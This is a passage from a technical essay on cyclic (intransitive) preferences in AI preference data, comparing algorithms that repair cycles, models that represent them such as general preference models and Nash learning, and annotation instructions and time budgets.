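| B over C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The squared margins add up to 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and the squared remainders to 3 × 49/9 = 16⅓. The cyclic part therefore accounts for 86% of the total, and the scores for 14%. Bradley–Terry and the Kemeny ranking give the same order, A, B, C, but HodgeRank also shows that this order describes the votes badly.

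The unexplained percentage isn't zero even when annotators agree perfectly. If all seven annotators ranked the responses A, B, C, every margin would be 7. Scores could fit these margins exactly only if the margin between A and C were the sum of the other two, so 11% would remain unexplained. Guessing every comparison at random would give 33% on average, and a cycle with three equal margins gives 100%. In the example with four annotators ranking A, B, C and three ranking B, C, A, the percentage is 32% although the majorities contain no cycle. A high percentage is therefore a reason to inspect the votes, but it doesn't measure how many cycles there are.

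### Pooling AI judges before deleting arrows

The methods so far turn votes into a ranking. Researchers have also used them to clean the data that models learn from, mostly data that AI judges produced. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, proposed an early version called GED:

1. Several AI judges compare every pair of responses in both presentation orders.
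2. The algorithm adds up their verdicts, so that each arrow's weight is the winner's margin.
3. It applies the greedy shortcut and deletes the arrows that point backwards.
4. It ranks each response by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

With the seven annotators as judges, GED would delete C→A. A then has a path to two responses, B to one, and C to none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

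In the main test, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and three much smaller models judged them. The researchers then scored the top-ranked answer.

| How the answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 51.29 |
| By one small judge | 52.04 to 52.73 |
| By three small judges, with cycles left in | 54.87 |
| By three small judges, with cycles removed | 56.05 |

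Pooling the judges added 2.1 points to the best single judge's result, and removing cycles added another 1.2. The gain from removing cycles amounts to about two more correct programs out of 164 on the programming benchmark, and four or five more correct solutions out of 400 on each of the school and competition mathematics benchmarks. These gains are small, but they are in correctness, not just consistency. Removing cycles also improved each judge's result when it worked alone, by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

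The comparison may still overstate the benefit of repairing cycles. Every response in a cycle can reach every other, so ranking them by the number of responses they can reach produces a tie, which GED breaks by an arbitrary label. If the version with cycles left in was ranked the same way, it was a weak baseline. Ranking by win totals would have been a fairer baseline because it can separate responses within a cycle.

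Hu and colleagues also prove that GED will almost certainly recover the true preferences given enough judges, if each judge is independently right more than half the time. But under that assumption, a majority vote on each pair would recover them too, so the proof supports adding judges more than it supports deleting arrows. Real AI judges also often violate the assumption, because they share biases and their errors are therefore not independent.

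Hu and colleagues then used GED to choose one of eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts as training examples. A Llama-2-7B model trained on these examples received an average score of 67.17 from a reward model, compared with 66.65 for one trained on the longest responses. The researchers didn't test a version with the cycles left in, so the results can't show whether removing them mattered.

### Deleting inconsistent training labels

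Cleaning can also remove judgements from a dataset before an AI judge learns from it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, took answers by 14 language models to the questions in AlpacaEval and had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare every pair in both orders. They cleaned its 182 judgements per question in four steps:

1. Draw an arrow for each pair on which both presentation orders agree, and record a tie, as a two-way arrow, where they conflict.
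2. Find each group of responses in which a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other.
3. Discard the arrows inside each group and rank its members by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as a tie.
4. Keep only the original judgements that agree with the new ranking.

This method kept about 80% of the data. It would keep none of the seven annotators' majority preferences. A, B and C form one group and win one majority each, so the new ranking is a three-way tie, which conflicts with all three original preferences. Removing a minimum feedback arc set would keep two of the three.

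Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on either the full or the cleaned data and tested it on answers from seven other models. Their main measure was the share of responses that fell into an inconsistent group. Averaged over five datasets, this share was 59.9% after training on the full data and 46.7% after training on the cleaned data. Removing a random 20% of the judgements instead gave 60.1%, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

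These figures are far higher than the cycle rates in earlier studies because they also count inconsistencies involving ties. A group is inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, and a single inconsistency like this can link many responses. Verdicts that conflict when the presentation order changes count as ties, so a judge can improve on this measure just by becoming less sensitive to order.

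Average agreement with about 2,500 human labels changed much less, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%, which is equivalent to about four of the roughly 650 questions. Yu and colleagues did not report human agreement for the model trained after random removal. Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied the training labels, agreed with people slightly more often (68.9%) than the judge trained on the cleaned data. It was less consistent than that judge, however, with 68% of responses falling into inconsistent groups in its judgements.

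### Deleting arrows from the reward

*Voting with the Graph* repairs judgements during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model being trained writes several responses, and an AI judge compares every pair. The greedy shortcut puts the responses in order and deletes the judgements that contradict that order. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining judgements.

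This version gives every arrow the same weight. In the cycle A→B→C→A, each response has one win and one loss, so the method has to choose arbitrarily which response to start with. If it starts with A, the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. If it starts with B, they are −1, 1 and 0. Rewards based on the original win totals would treat all three responses equally, which arguably better describes what the judge reported.

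Liu and colleagues argue that an arrow (a judgement that one response is better than another) is usually a mistake if it belongs to many cycles. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, a true ranking and independent errors, 85% of the deleted arrows were wrong, compared with 20% of all arrows. This advantage depends on having enough responses to expose a mistake. With three responses and a judge that is right 90% of the time, 90% of cycles contain one wrong arrow and 10% contain two. An arrow chosen at random from a cycle is wrong only 37% of the time, so deleting it usually removes a correct judgement.

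#### Results and random variation

They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge, then had GPT-4.1 score the results on a set of difficult questions, Arena-Hard. The untrained model scored 49.1. Each method had five training runs, and the table shows the mean and standard deviation:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Win rate, no repair | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random arrow from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
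| Reverse a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Greedy repair | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Greedy repair came first, but its lead of 1.3 points over no repair is only about twice its standard error (p ≈ 0.09).

The HodgeRank result is another reason for caution. When a judge has compared every pair once, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is the same measure on a different scale, and the training method rescales all rewards. The two should therefore perform equally well unless they treat ties differently. Yet their results differ by 0.9 points, which is more than half the size of the gap between greedy repair and no repair.

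Greedy repair also gives the same reward as counting wins minus losses when the judgements contain no cycle, so it can affect only the prompts that have cycles. On a separate benchmark with four responses per prompt, the judge's comparisons contained a cycle for 6.7% of prompts. Cycles were probably more common in training, where all the responses came from one model.

#### A change of instructions in the same experiment

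Liu and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions, which allows a rare comparison of instructions with algorithmic correction. Two of their prompts list the same criteria in the same order of priority. In one, they told the judge to find a winner whenever possible, and in the other, to declare a tie whenever in any doubt.

| Instructions to the judge | Prompts with a cycle | Score without repair | Score with greedy repair |
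|---|---|---|---|
| Find a winner | 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Declare a tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 |

Changing only the instructions raised the score by 1.4 points, repair alone raised it by 1.2, and doing both raised it by 2.2. These comparisons are imprecise, since the standard deviations are again about one point, but they provide no evidence that the algorithm helped more than one paragraph of instructions. However, the cautious instructions lowered the judge's accuracy on questions with a known human preference from 82.0% to 76.8%.

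### Reversing labels with outside evidence

These algorithms use only the judgements in the graph. *Skywork-Reward-V2* instead describes a pipeline that checks labels with reward models and human verification. The pipeline started with 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets and processed them in two stages.

In the first stage, human annotators verified labels according to a detailed protocol, using search engines and AI tools where necessary. The developers trained a reward model, looked for pairs that resembled its mistakes, and had AI judges label these pairs using similar human-verified examples as a guide. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. They also trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified labels.

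The second stage automatically kept a label if the gold reward model agreed with it and either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage did too. The developers then experimented with swapping the preferred and rejected responses in pairs whose labels failed this test.

This filter prevents cycles without searching for them. It checks one label at a time against a reward model's scores, and labels that all agree with the same model's scores cannot form a cycle. In the seven-annotator example, suppose the gold reward model ranks the responses C, A, B. The filter would keep C over A and A over B, and would reject B over C, even though the vote for B was 5–2. Because the filter doesn't use vote counts, the quality of its decisions depends on whether the reward model learned something reliable from other prompts.

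People largely agreed with the filter's decisions. In a random sample, they endorsed 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. In an early version of the pipeline, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was:

- 72.2 with the original labels;
- 74.2 with automatic filtering that used no human guidance;
- 79.0 with human-guided filtering;
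- 83.0 with human-guided filtering and reversed labels.

In the final version, an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.8 when trained on 26 million filtered pairs and 88.6 when the developers added reversed pairs from the 14 million they had discarded.

Reversal therefore helped here, whereas in *Voting with the Graph*, reversing random arrows scored slightly lower than leaving them alone. The difference makes sense because reversing labels improves the data only if more than half of them are wrong. Human reviewers estimated that 92% of the labels reversed in Skywork had been wrong, but a random arrow in a three-response cycle may have only a 37% chance of being wrong.

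### Removing cycles or removing hard pairs

Cycles are most common among responses of similar quality, so an algorithm that deletes cyclic judgements also tends to delete close ones. A model may then improve simply because it no longer learns from pairs that were nearly a coin toss. The four experiments differ in how well they rule this out, and in whose judgements they repaired:

| Method | Judgements repaired | Main check on the result | Could the gain come from dropping hard pairs? |
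|---|---|---|---|
| GED | AI judges | Mostly questions with correct answers | Unlikely in the selection test, which used the same questions and judgements with and without repair |
| ELSPR | One AI judge | Consistency, and agreement with human labels | Yes |
| *Voting with the Graph* | One AI judge | Scores from other AI judges | Possibly, but the gain itself is uncertain |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Public data with human and AI labels | Human review and reward model benchmarks | Not entirely, since adding reversed pairs back helped further |

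ELSPR has the clearest problem, because it removes many close pairs whether or not they belong to a true cycle. If a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, its verdicts on a pair contradict each other when the order is swapped, and the cleaned data can include at most one of them. A control that drops the pairs with conflicting verdicts and leaves the remaining cycles in place would be better than random removal, which takes out easy and hard pairs alike.

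The Skywork gains came from more accurate labels. The developers looked for pairs that were difficult for their reward model, and their results don't separate labels in cycles from other wrong labels. GED's selection test remains the best evidence that removing cycles is useful in itself, but the effect was small and all the judges were AI models.

None of the four experiments isolated the effect of removing cycles from human comparisons. To do so, researchers could collect several votes on every pair of responses to each prompt and train three reward models: one on all the votes, one without the majority preferences in a minimum feedback arc set, and one without an equal number of majority preferences that have the same margins but lie outside any cycle. If the second model predicted new human judgements better than the third, the cycles themselves would have been making predictions less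 accurate.

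## What repair loses, and models that keep the cycles

Repair assumes that some judgement in a cycle is wrong, that the data are enough to identify which one, and that removing it improves the scores. Each assumption can fail, so some researchers leave the cycles in the data and build models that can represent them.

### A cycle does not show which judgement is wrong

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C, and an annotator compares each pair once. Each judgement is right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answers form a cycle, one judgement is wrong with probability p and two are wrong with probability 1 − p. Reversing one at random restores the true ranking only if exactly one was wrong and the algorithm happens to pick it. The probability is

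p × 1/3 = p/3,

or 30% if the annotator is right 90% of the time. Even for a nearly perfect annotator, it is never more than one in three. A cleverer rule can't do better if all rankings were equally likely beforehand. The cycle A→B→C→A contradicts the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B exactly once each, so it supports them equally.

Reversing the wrong judgement also adds an error. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and only the last judgement is wrong, then reversing the first gives the order B, C, A, which has two pairs in the wrong order. When judgements are 90% accurate, reversing one at random raises the average number of wrong judgements in a cycle of three from 1.1 to 1.37.

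The obvious reply is that projects can collect more information. The table shows how much two kinds of evidence help an annotator pool that is right 90% of the time:

| Evidence about the cycle A→B→C→A | Chance that the best-supported ranking is true |
|---|---|
| One judgement per pair | 30% |
| A fourth response, D, which loses to A and B but beats C | 56% |
| Three votes per pair: 3–0 for A over B, 3–0 for B over C, 2–1 for C over A | 97% |

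The fourth response, D, helps because it creates a second cycle, A→D→C→A, and a single mistake, C over A, would explain both. If D had lost to all three other responses, its comparisons would have given no information about the first cycle. Votes help more because the ranking A, B, C contradicts only two of the nine votes, while every other ranking contradicts at least four.

Stated confidence helps less in deciding which preference to reverse. In the study of chatbot memory, if random error explains all the changes, the repeat rates imply that people's "much better" choices were right about 85% of the time and their "slightly better" ones about 71%. Reversing the slight preference in a cycle with two strong ones would then restore the true ranking 43% of the time, compared with 27% for reversing one of the three at random.

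So this objection applies only to repairing sparse data. With three responses and one vote per pair, an algorithm's correction is mostly a guess, but several independent votes per pair often provide enough evidence for it to be more than that.

### Fitted scores need some contradictory votes

Removing every contradiction can make Bradley–Terry scores impossible to fit. Finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The mathematician Lester Ford established this condition in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

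A response that has never lost breaks the condition, because raising its score always improves the fit. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes a fast fitting algorithm that sends such a score to infinity in a single step.

Fully repaired data always fail Ford's condition. If every remaining vote agrees with one ordering, the top response has never lost. Consider again the seven annotators who preferred A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2, and C to A by 4–3. The table shows what Bradley–Terry scores predict after different repairs:

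| Votes used | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual share of votes* | *71%* | *71%* | *43%* |
| All 21 | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| All except the four for C over A | 76% | 76% | 90% |
| Only the 13 that agree with A, B, C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deleting four votes makes the model assign a 90% probability to a preference that most of the annotators rejected. Deleting all eight votes that contradict the ordering raises the probability of every preference in it to 100%. The model estimates how far apart two responses are from how often the worse one wins, so if the worse one never wins, the data contain no information about the distance.

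Whether this does harm depends on the deleted votes. If the four votes for C were mistakes, 90% could be closer to the truth than 59%. But a 4–3 split gives little reason to think they were.

#### One-sided data in preference training

In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a setting, β, meant to keep the model close to its starting point. If annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of writing the preferred response rather than the other by nine. If the data contain only votes for the preferred response, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the best-fitting model never writes the rejected response, however large β is, so β no longer restrains the model.

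Azar and colleagues proposed replacing DPO's loss with a squared error that pulls the gap towards a fixed, finite target. Later methods built on similar ideas. Some treat labels as uncertain, counting a single vote as, say, a 90% preference. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a squared error, training the language model to match the difference between two rewards. The target is finite as long as the rewards are, but the rewards may come from a model trained on one-sided data.

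Ordinary preference data usually fail Ford's condition even before any repair. When a prompt has two responses and one vote, one response has won every comparison. The scores stay moderate partly because developers stop training early, and partly because the reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so opposite labels on similar prompts push the scores in opposite directions. A repair that removes those opposite labels also removes some of what keeps the scores moderate.

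#### Regularisation as a replacement

Regularisation penalises extreme scores and guarantees finite ones, so defenders of repair can argue that it already solves the problem. Newman's version is equivalent to giving every response two fictitious comparisons with an average opponent, one won and one lost. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) instead adds a small fraction of a vote in each direction for every pair that annotators compared. Finite scores then exist as long as the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others.

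Both methods put invented contradictions where real ones are missing. The invented ones are the same for every pair, whereas real upsets are common between similar responses and rare between very different ones. Suppose annotators really prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a repair reverses every vote for B. With Newman's method, the predictions are:

| Votes | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
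| 10 | 86% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% |

As the data grow, the two fictitious comparisons carry less weight, so the unrepaired estimate becomes more accurate and the repaired one becomes worse. Regularisation therefore works well for sparse data, but it can't recover the distances that a thorough repair has erased. A project can avoid this problem by using the repaired ordering to decide which response is better and the original votes to decide by how much.

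### Overruled opinions and hidden faults

Even a repair that finds the best ordering may contradict the votes of people who made no mistake. In the seven-annotator example, the best ordering contradicts only one more vote than the majority preferences do.

Repair loses much more when the cycle comes from a real division of opinion. Suppose 900 people judge the answers about moss and split evenly between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of 600 to 300 now prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The votes give no reason to overrule one majority instead of another, so the software's tie-breaking rule decides. If that rule always favours the first response in the file, the order of the responses can determine which majority is overruled.

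Any single ranking must disappoint somebody, whoever produces it. But instructions that set priorities at least make clear whom they favour, while using an algorithm involves the same kind of choice without anyone having to defend it.

Repair can also conceal a fault in the instructions. Ten careful annotators who apply the threshold rule for harmlessness to the three answers about cleaning products will all produce the same cycle. The algorithm then reverses one of the three results and returns a consistent ordering. If all combinations of scores are equally common, the rule produces cycles in only 1.3% of triples, so the project would record a reassuringly low rate of repairs.

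However, repair hides a bad instruction mainly when the project discards the judgements that repair deleted or changed, because they contain the evidence. Ten independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time would all be wrong about the same pair only once in ten billion comparisons, so random error can't explain a unanimous cycle. The direction of the cycles is also evidence, because random errors produce cycles in both directions, while this rule always produces cycles in which annotators accept small losses of harmlessness in exchange for helpfulness until the total loss becomes too large.

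### Giving each response more than one number

A general preference model keeps the cycles by replacing the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version, by Zhang and colleagues, each response has two numbers, which place it at a point on a plane. The preference score of A over B is

(length of A's arrow) × (length of B's arrow) × sin(angle from A to B),

where each arrow runs from the centre of the plane to the response's point and the angle is measured anticlockwise. A beats B if B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. If A, B and C are spaced evenly around a circle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same amount.

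The same formula can reproduce Bradley–Terry. If all the points lie on a horizontal line above the centre, the preference score depends only on the difference between two points' horizontal positions, which act as ordinary scores. More complicated patterns need more planes, and the model adds up the results from each, weighting them according to the prompt. With enough planes, it can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

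Having a model read each response separately takes less computation than having it read every pair together. Nine responses need nine readings instead of 36, and the result can't depend on which response comes first.

#### What the tests show

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of artificial cycles, each with 216 to 363 examples, and it predicted every preference correctly. The single-score model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. No ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its highest possible result was 67%. Three of its four results were within six points of that, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as close to guessing.

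The general model also did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. Its best version scored 82.3% against 74.9% when both models were built on Gemma-2B, a small language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% when they were built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Because the pairs are separate, they can't form cycles, and the improvement must have another cause, such as the model's extra flexibility.

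The general model's advantage also didn't carry over to RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark where a model must pick the best of four responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that with Gemma-2B, the general model scored 55.3% or 56.4%, depending on its size, and Bradley–Terry scored 55.9%. With Llama, the general model scored 69.7% or 70.1%, and Bradley–Terry scored 70.1%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

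A preference model that contains cycles doesn't identify a best response, so developers need a different training goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed one in 2023 with Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues describe as a game between two language models. Both models answer the same prompt, and each is trained to write the response people would prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no opponent can beat more than half the time on average.

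In an even cycle, the equilibrium is to write each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the majorities differ in size, so do the shares. For the seven annotators, the winning margins were 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. The equilibrium is to write A three times in seven, B once and C three times. Against this mixture:

- A gains 3 × 1/7 from beating B and loses 1 × 3/7 to C;
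- B gains 3 × 3/7 from beating C and loses 3 × 3/7 to A;
- C gains 1 × 3/7 from beating A and loses 3 × 1/7 to B.

Every total is zero, so no response has an advantage. The Kemeny ranking puts C last and would lead a model to write only A, even though four of the seven annotators prefer C to A.

Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority. If there are no exact ties, the mixture includes at least three responses. They argue that mixing preserves minority preferences, whereas ordinary training tends to collapse towards the highest-scoring response. But this protection depends on preferences forming a cycle, however large the minority is. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium is to write A every time, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. Mixing may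 also give two users different answers to the same question, which is easier to defend for matters of taste than for facts.

#### Training by self-play

In practice, a model can play against its own responses. Zhang and colleagues have it write several responses to each prompt, score each one by its average preference against the whole sample, and make the high scorers more likely. Each response again gets a single score, but the score depends on what the model currently writes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, and the model writes A 80% of the time and the others 10% each. C has the highest average because it beats A, so training makes C more common. As C spreads, B gains, and then A. Averaged over many rounds, the frequencies of the three responses approach the equilibrium.

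Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way for three rounds, using either kind of preference model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the results with its own answers to the AlpacaEval questions:

| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
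| General, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The general model won more often, but its answers were much longer. After the adjustment for length, it did worse at both sizes. The same reversal occurred with another self-play method. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the model with the longest answers scored 7.54 out of 10, down from 8.03 before training.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the general model may value answers that cover several aspects of a question, which tend to be longer. When they corrected for length during training, the adjusted win rates after one round were practically the same for both kinds of preference model (45.6% and 45.5%). These experiments provide little evidence that representing cycles improves a language model's answers.

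### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* combines the two approaches. Its hybrid model gives each response an ordinary score as well as a position on one or more planes:

preference for A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic part.

HodgeRank splits votes the same way, but it reports the cyclic remainder as a sign of poor fit. The hybrid model learns that remainder and uses it to predict preferences.

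A separate score lets a model represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, by giving that response a higher score. Suppose D beats A, B and C, which form a cycle. On a single plane without the score, D can beat only responses within half a turn, but A, B and C surround the centre, so D cannot beat all three. A second plane solves this example, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of planes, some larger cycle leaves no position from which D could beat every member.

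A test on artificial data supported the argument. Each prompt had one dominant response and three others that formed a cycle. The models first learned to recognise the dominant response, which brought their accuracy to about 75%. The hybrid completed this stage faster than a general model with two planes. Both then learned the cycle, and the hybrid reached a higher final accuracy. A general model with one plane never learned the cycle.

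#### Results on real benchmarks

On RewardBench 2, the best hybrid beat the best alternative by 57.6% to 56.4% with Gemma-2B and by 71.0% to 70.1% with Llama. The researchers emphasize the questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid scored 74.5% with Llama and both alternatives scored 73.5%. The published percentages imply about 102 such questions, so the difference is one question. Small design changes mattered about as much as the hybrid's overall lead. In the larger Llama version, removing the limit on the size of the cyclic numbers raised the average by 0.6 points.

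The results of training language models are more impressive. With a preference model based on Gemma-2B, the hybrid and a new training schedule achieved a 46.8% win rate on Arena-Hard. The general model and Bradley–Terry, both with standard self-play, achieved 42.1% and 40.9%. When the researchers trained a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.2%, against 48.8% with Bradley–Terry. AI judges decided all of these comparisons.

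The cycles' contribution to this result is less clear. The schedule introduces the cyclic part gradually, with weights of 2 for the ordinary scores and 0 for the cyclic part in the first of three rounds, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. In a separate test on AlpacaEval, this schedule achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant equal weights and 38.7% for the opposite schedule, which began with only the cyclic part. Most of the useful signal may therefore have come from the ordinary scores.

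The separation is also imperfect. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the responses' positions average to the centre of the plane. In one trained model, the average was (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part favoured some responses overall. The size of the cyclic part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Mistakes preserved as values

A model that can represent any cycle can also learn cycles that nobody would defend. Zhang and colleagues built artificial test cycles by labelling one pair by honesty, for example, the next by helpfulness and the third by another quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* used the same method. An annotator who changed criteria between pairs like this would probably be responding to vague instructions rather than expressing a considered preference. Perfect accuracy on such data shows that a model can learn a cycle,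 but not whether learning it is desirable.

The objection also has a statistical version. Fang and colleagues point out that scoring n responses takes only n − 1 free parameters, while unrestricted preferences take n(n − 1)/2. For nine responses, the counts are 8 and 36. If annotators judge each pair once, an unrestricted model has one parameter per judgment and can fit every mistake. Bradley–Terry has too few parameters to do this, so it has to average errors out.

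Keeping a cycle is still better than breaking it at random. When an annotator who is right 90% of the time produces a three-way cycle, each judgement in it has a 63% chance of being correct, and reversing one at random lowers the average to 54%. The danger is that a model that keeps the cycle can be too confident in it. With the scaling that Zhang and colleagues used in training, the model predicts that each of three responses spaced evenly around a circle beats the next about 99.98% of the time.

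Because a preference model learns from thousands of prompts, random slips should largely cancel out, leaving only recurring cycles. But these cycles can come from systematic mistakes as well as from values. Fatigue, a preference for whichever response comes first, and a faulty threshold rule can all produce the same pattern repeatedly. Most of Tversky's participants thought their choices should be transitive, so even a stable cycle may not be one that the person endorses.

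A mixture model can also keep the information in cycles that come from disagreement. It assumes several groups of annotators, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. In the moss example, one group could want practical steps, another a quick read and a third a friendly explanation. Their combined preferences form a cycle even though no single group's preferences do. The model therefore explains the cycle as well as reproducing it, and it can't represent one person's inconsistency as a cyclic value.

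The groups are hard to find. According to Fang and colleagues, different mixtures can produce identical pairwise results. Researchers have proved that two groups can almost always be recovered from data on every pair of at least five responses, but many other cases remain unsolved. Typical preference data have only two responses per prompt, too few for this result to apply.

None of these experiments used cycles that people had produced. Researchers could test the models directly by having the same annotators compare all three pairs in each triple several times, training each kind of model on the early answers, and checking which one best predicts the later ones. If the general model predicted better only because it reproduced choices that annotators reject when shown the cycle, that would be a reason not to train on its predictions.

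## Choosing between instructions and repair

A project that trains a reward model with one score per response has to either prevent cycles before annotators answer or remove them afterwards. Repair works best when most judgements are right and the wrong ones are scattered, because the right ones can then outweigh them. It can't correct a faulty rule that annotators share or reconcile people who want different things. Instructions can address both problems, but they don't stop people from making accidental mistakes.

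The pattern of the cycles gives some indication of the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change when the same pair comes back, and cycles run in both directions | Random error | More votes, then repair |
| Answers change on content that gives little basis for a preference | Non-attitudes | A tie option, or leaving the pair out |
| Answers change with the wording or with the other response on the screen | Constructed preferences | Instructions that fix the criteria |
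| Careful annotators repeat the same cycle in the same direction | A rule based on gaps | A rule based on scores |
| Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle | Different readings of a criterion, or different values | A clearer definition, or a decision about whose judgement counts |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. They would exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task where people misunderstand it, and train only on the remaining preferences. Projects can't do much of this by choosing annotators in advance, because in PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Projects have to test people on repeated items instead. A small set may be enough, although nobody yet knows how small.

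When each prompt has only two responses, there are no cycles within a prompt to repair, so instructions and extra votes are the main ways to improve the judgements.

### Fixed costs and costs per comparison

Repair algorithms usually take a fraction of a second per prompt, but they are reliable only with several votes per pair. For a project with 10,000 pairs, collecting three votes per pair instead of one adds 640 hours of work if each comparison takes 1.92 minutes, the median for the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

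Testing instructions takes about the same amount of annotator time however large the project is. If three annotators compare every pair among four responses to each of 30 prompts, they make 540 comparisons, which takes about 17 hours at the same speed. Collecting two extra votes per pair takes that long once a project has 270 pairs. A small project may therefore save time by collecting extra votes instead of testing instructions, while a large one should test its instructions first, provided that instructions can fix the cause of the cycles. Drafting instructions and training annotators add to the time, and a complicated rule may slow down every comparison.

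### What a project can undo

Researchers who keep the original votes can repair them again by another method. For example, they can compute the Kemeny ranking now, fit Bradley–Terry scores next year, and compare the results.

Instructions shape annotators' judgements. If annotators made 10,000 comparisons under a threshold rule and researchers later decide to use fixed weights, no algorithm can work out the answers they would have given under fixed weights. Repeating the comparisons would take 320 hours at one vote per pair. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those from a data company and $1,000 an hour for those from their partner firms, so the second round would cost $40,000 or $320,000.

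The effects of vague instructions can't be undone either, so minimal instructions followed by repair aren't necessarily better. If some annotators took "helpful" to mean informative and others took it to mean supportive, researchers can't tell from the votes which meaning each annotator used.

Instructions are easier to change when annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't, and proposes a method in which they report the guideline along with the label. For example, if all combinations of scores are equally likely, harmlessness decides 48% of pairs under the threshold rule for harmlessness and helpfulness. Strict priority for harmlessness gives the same answer on those pairs, so a project that switched to it would need to relabel at most the other 52%, provided it had recorded which part of the old rule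 decided each label.

If annotators had also recorded their scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, the project could calculate preferences under the new rule from those scores, without collecting more data. But scoring takes time, and people may write down scores that justify a choice they have already made.

### A time budget for six responses

In JudgmentBench, the median time was 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare one pair of answers. These times are for a single judgement, not for all three judgements on a task. The lawyers' total time is consistent with this reading, since they spent 242 hours and 15 minutes on 3,013 timed judgements, an average of 4.8 minutes each.

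The table shows the minutes one annotator would need at those speeds:

| Responses | Score each with a rubric | Compare all pairs | Efficient sort, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| **6** | **28.4** | **28.8** | **19.2** |
| 9 | 42.6 | 69.1 | 36.5 |

For six responses, scoring each one and comparing all 15 pairs take almost the same time, but they provide different information:

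- *Rubric scores* show which criteria each response met, and the project can change the weights later. The scores can't reveal a cycle, and the budget leaves out the time that experts need to write the rubric.
- *All 15 comparisons* show whether the annotator's preferences form an ordering and often which answer is out of place. The lawyers' comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often than their rubric scores did, though length may explain much of the difference.
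- *A sort* needs at most ten comparisons and saves a third of the time, but it forces an ordering. Two extra questions about skipped pairs would bring the total to 23 minutes and catch some of the contradictions.

A real budget should be larger, because a few judgements take much longer than the median. If every judgement had taken the median time for its format, the average would have been 3.3 minutes instead of 4.8, so adding about 45% to the estimated time is reasonable.

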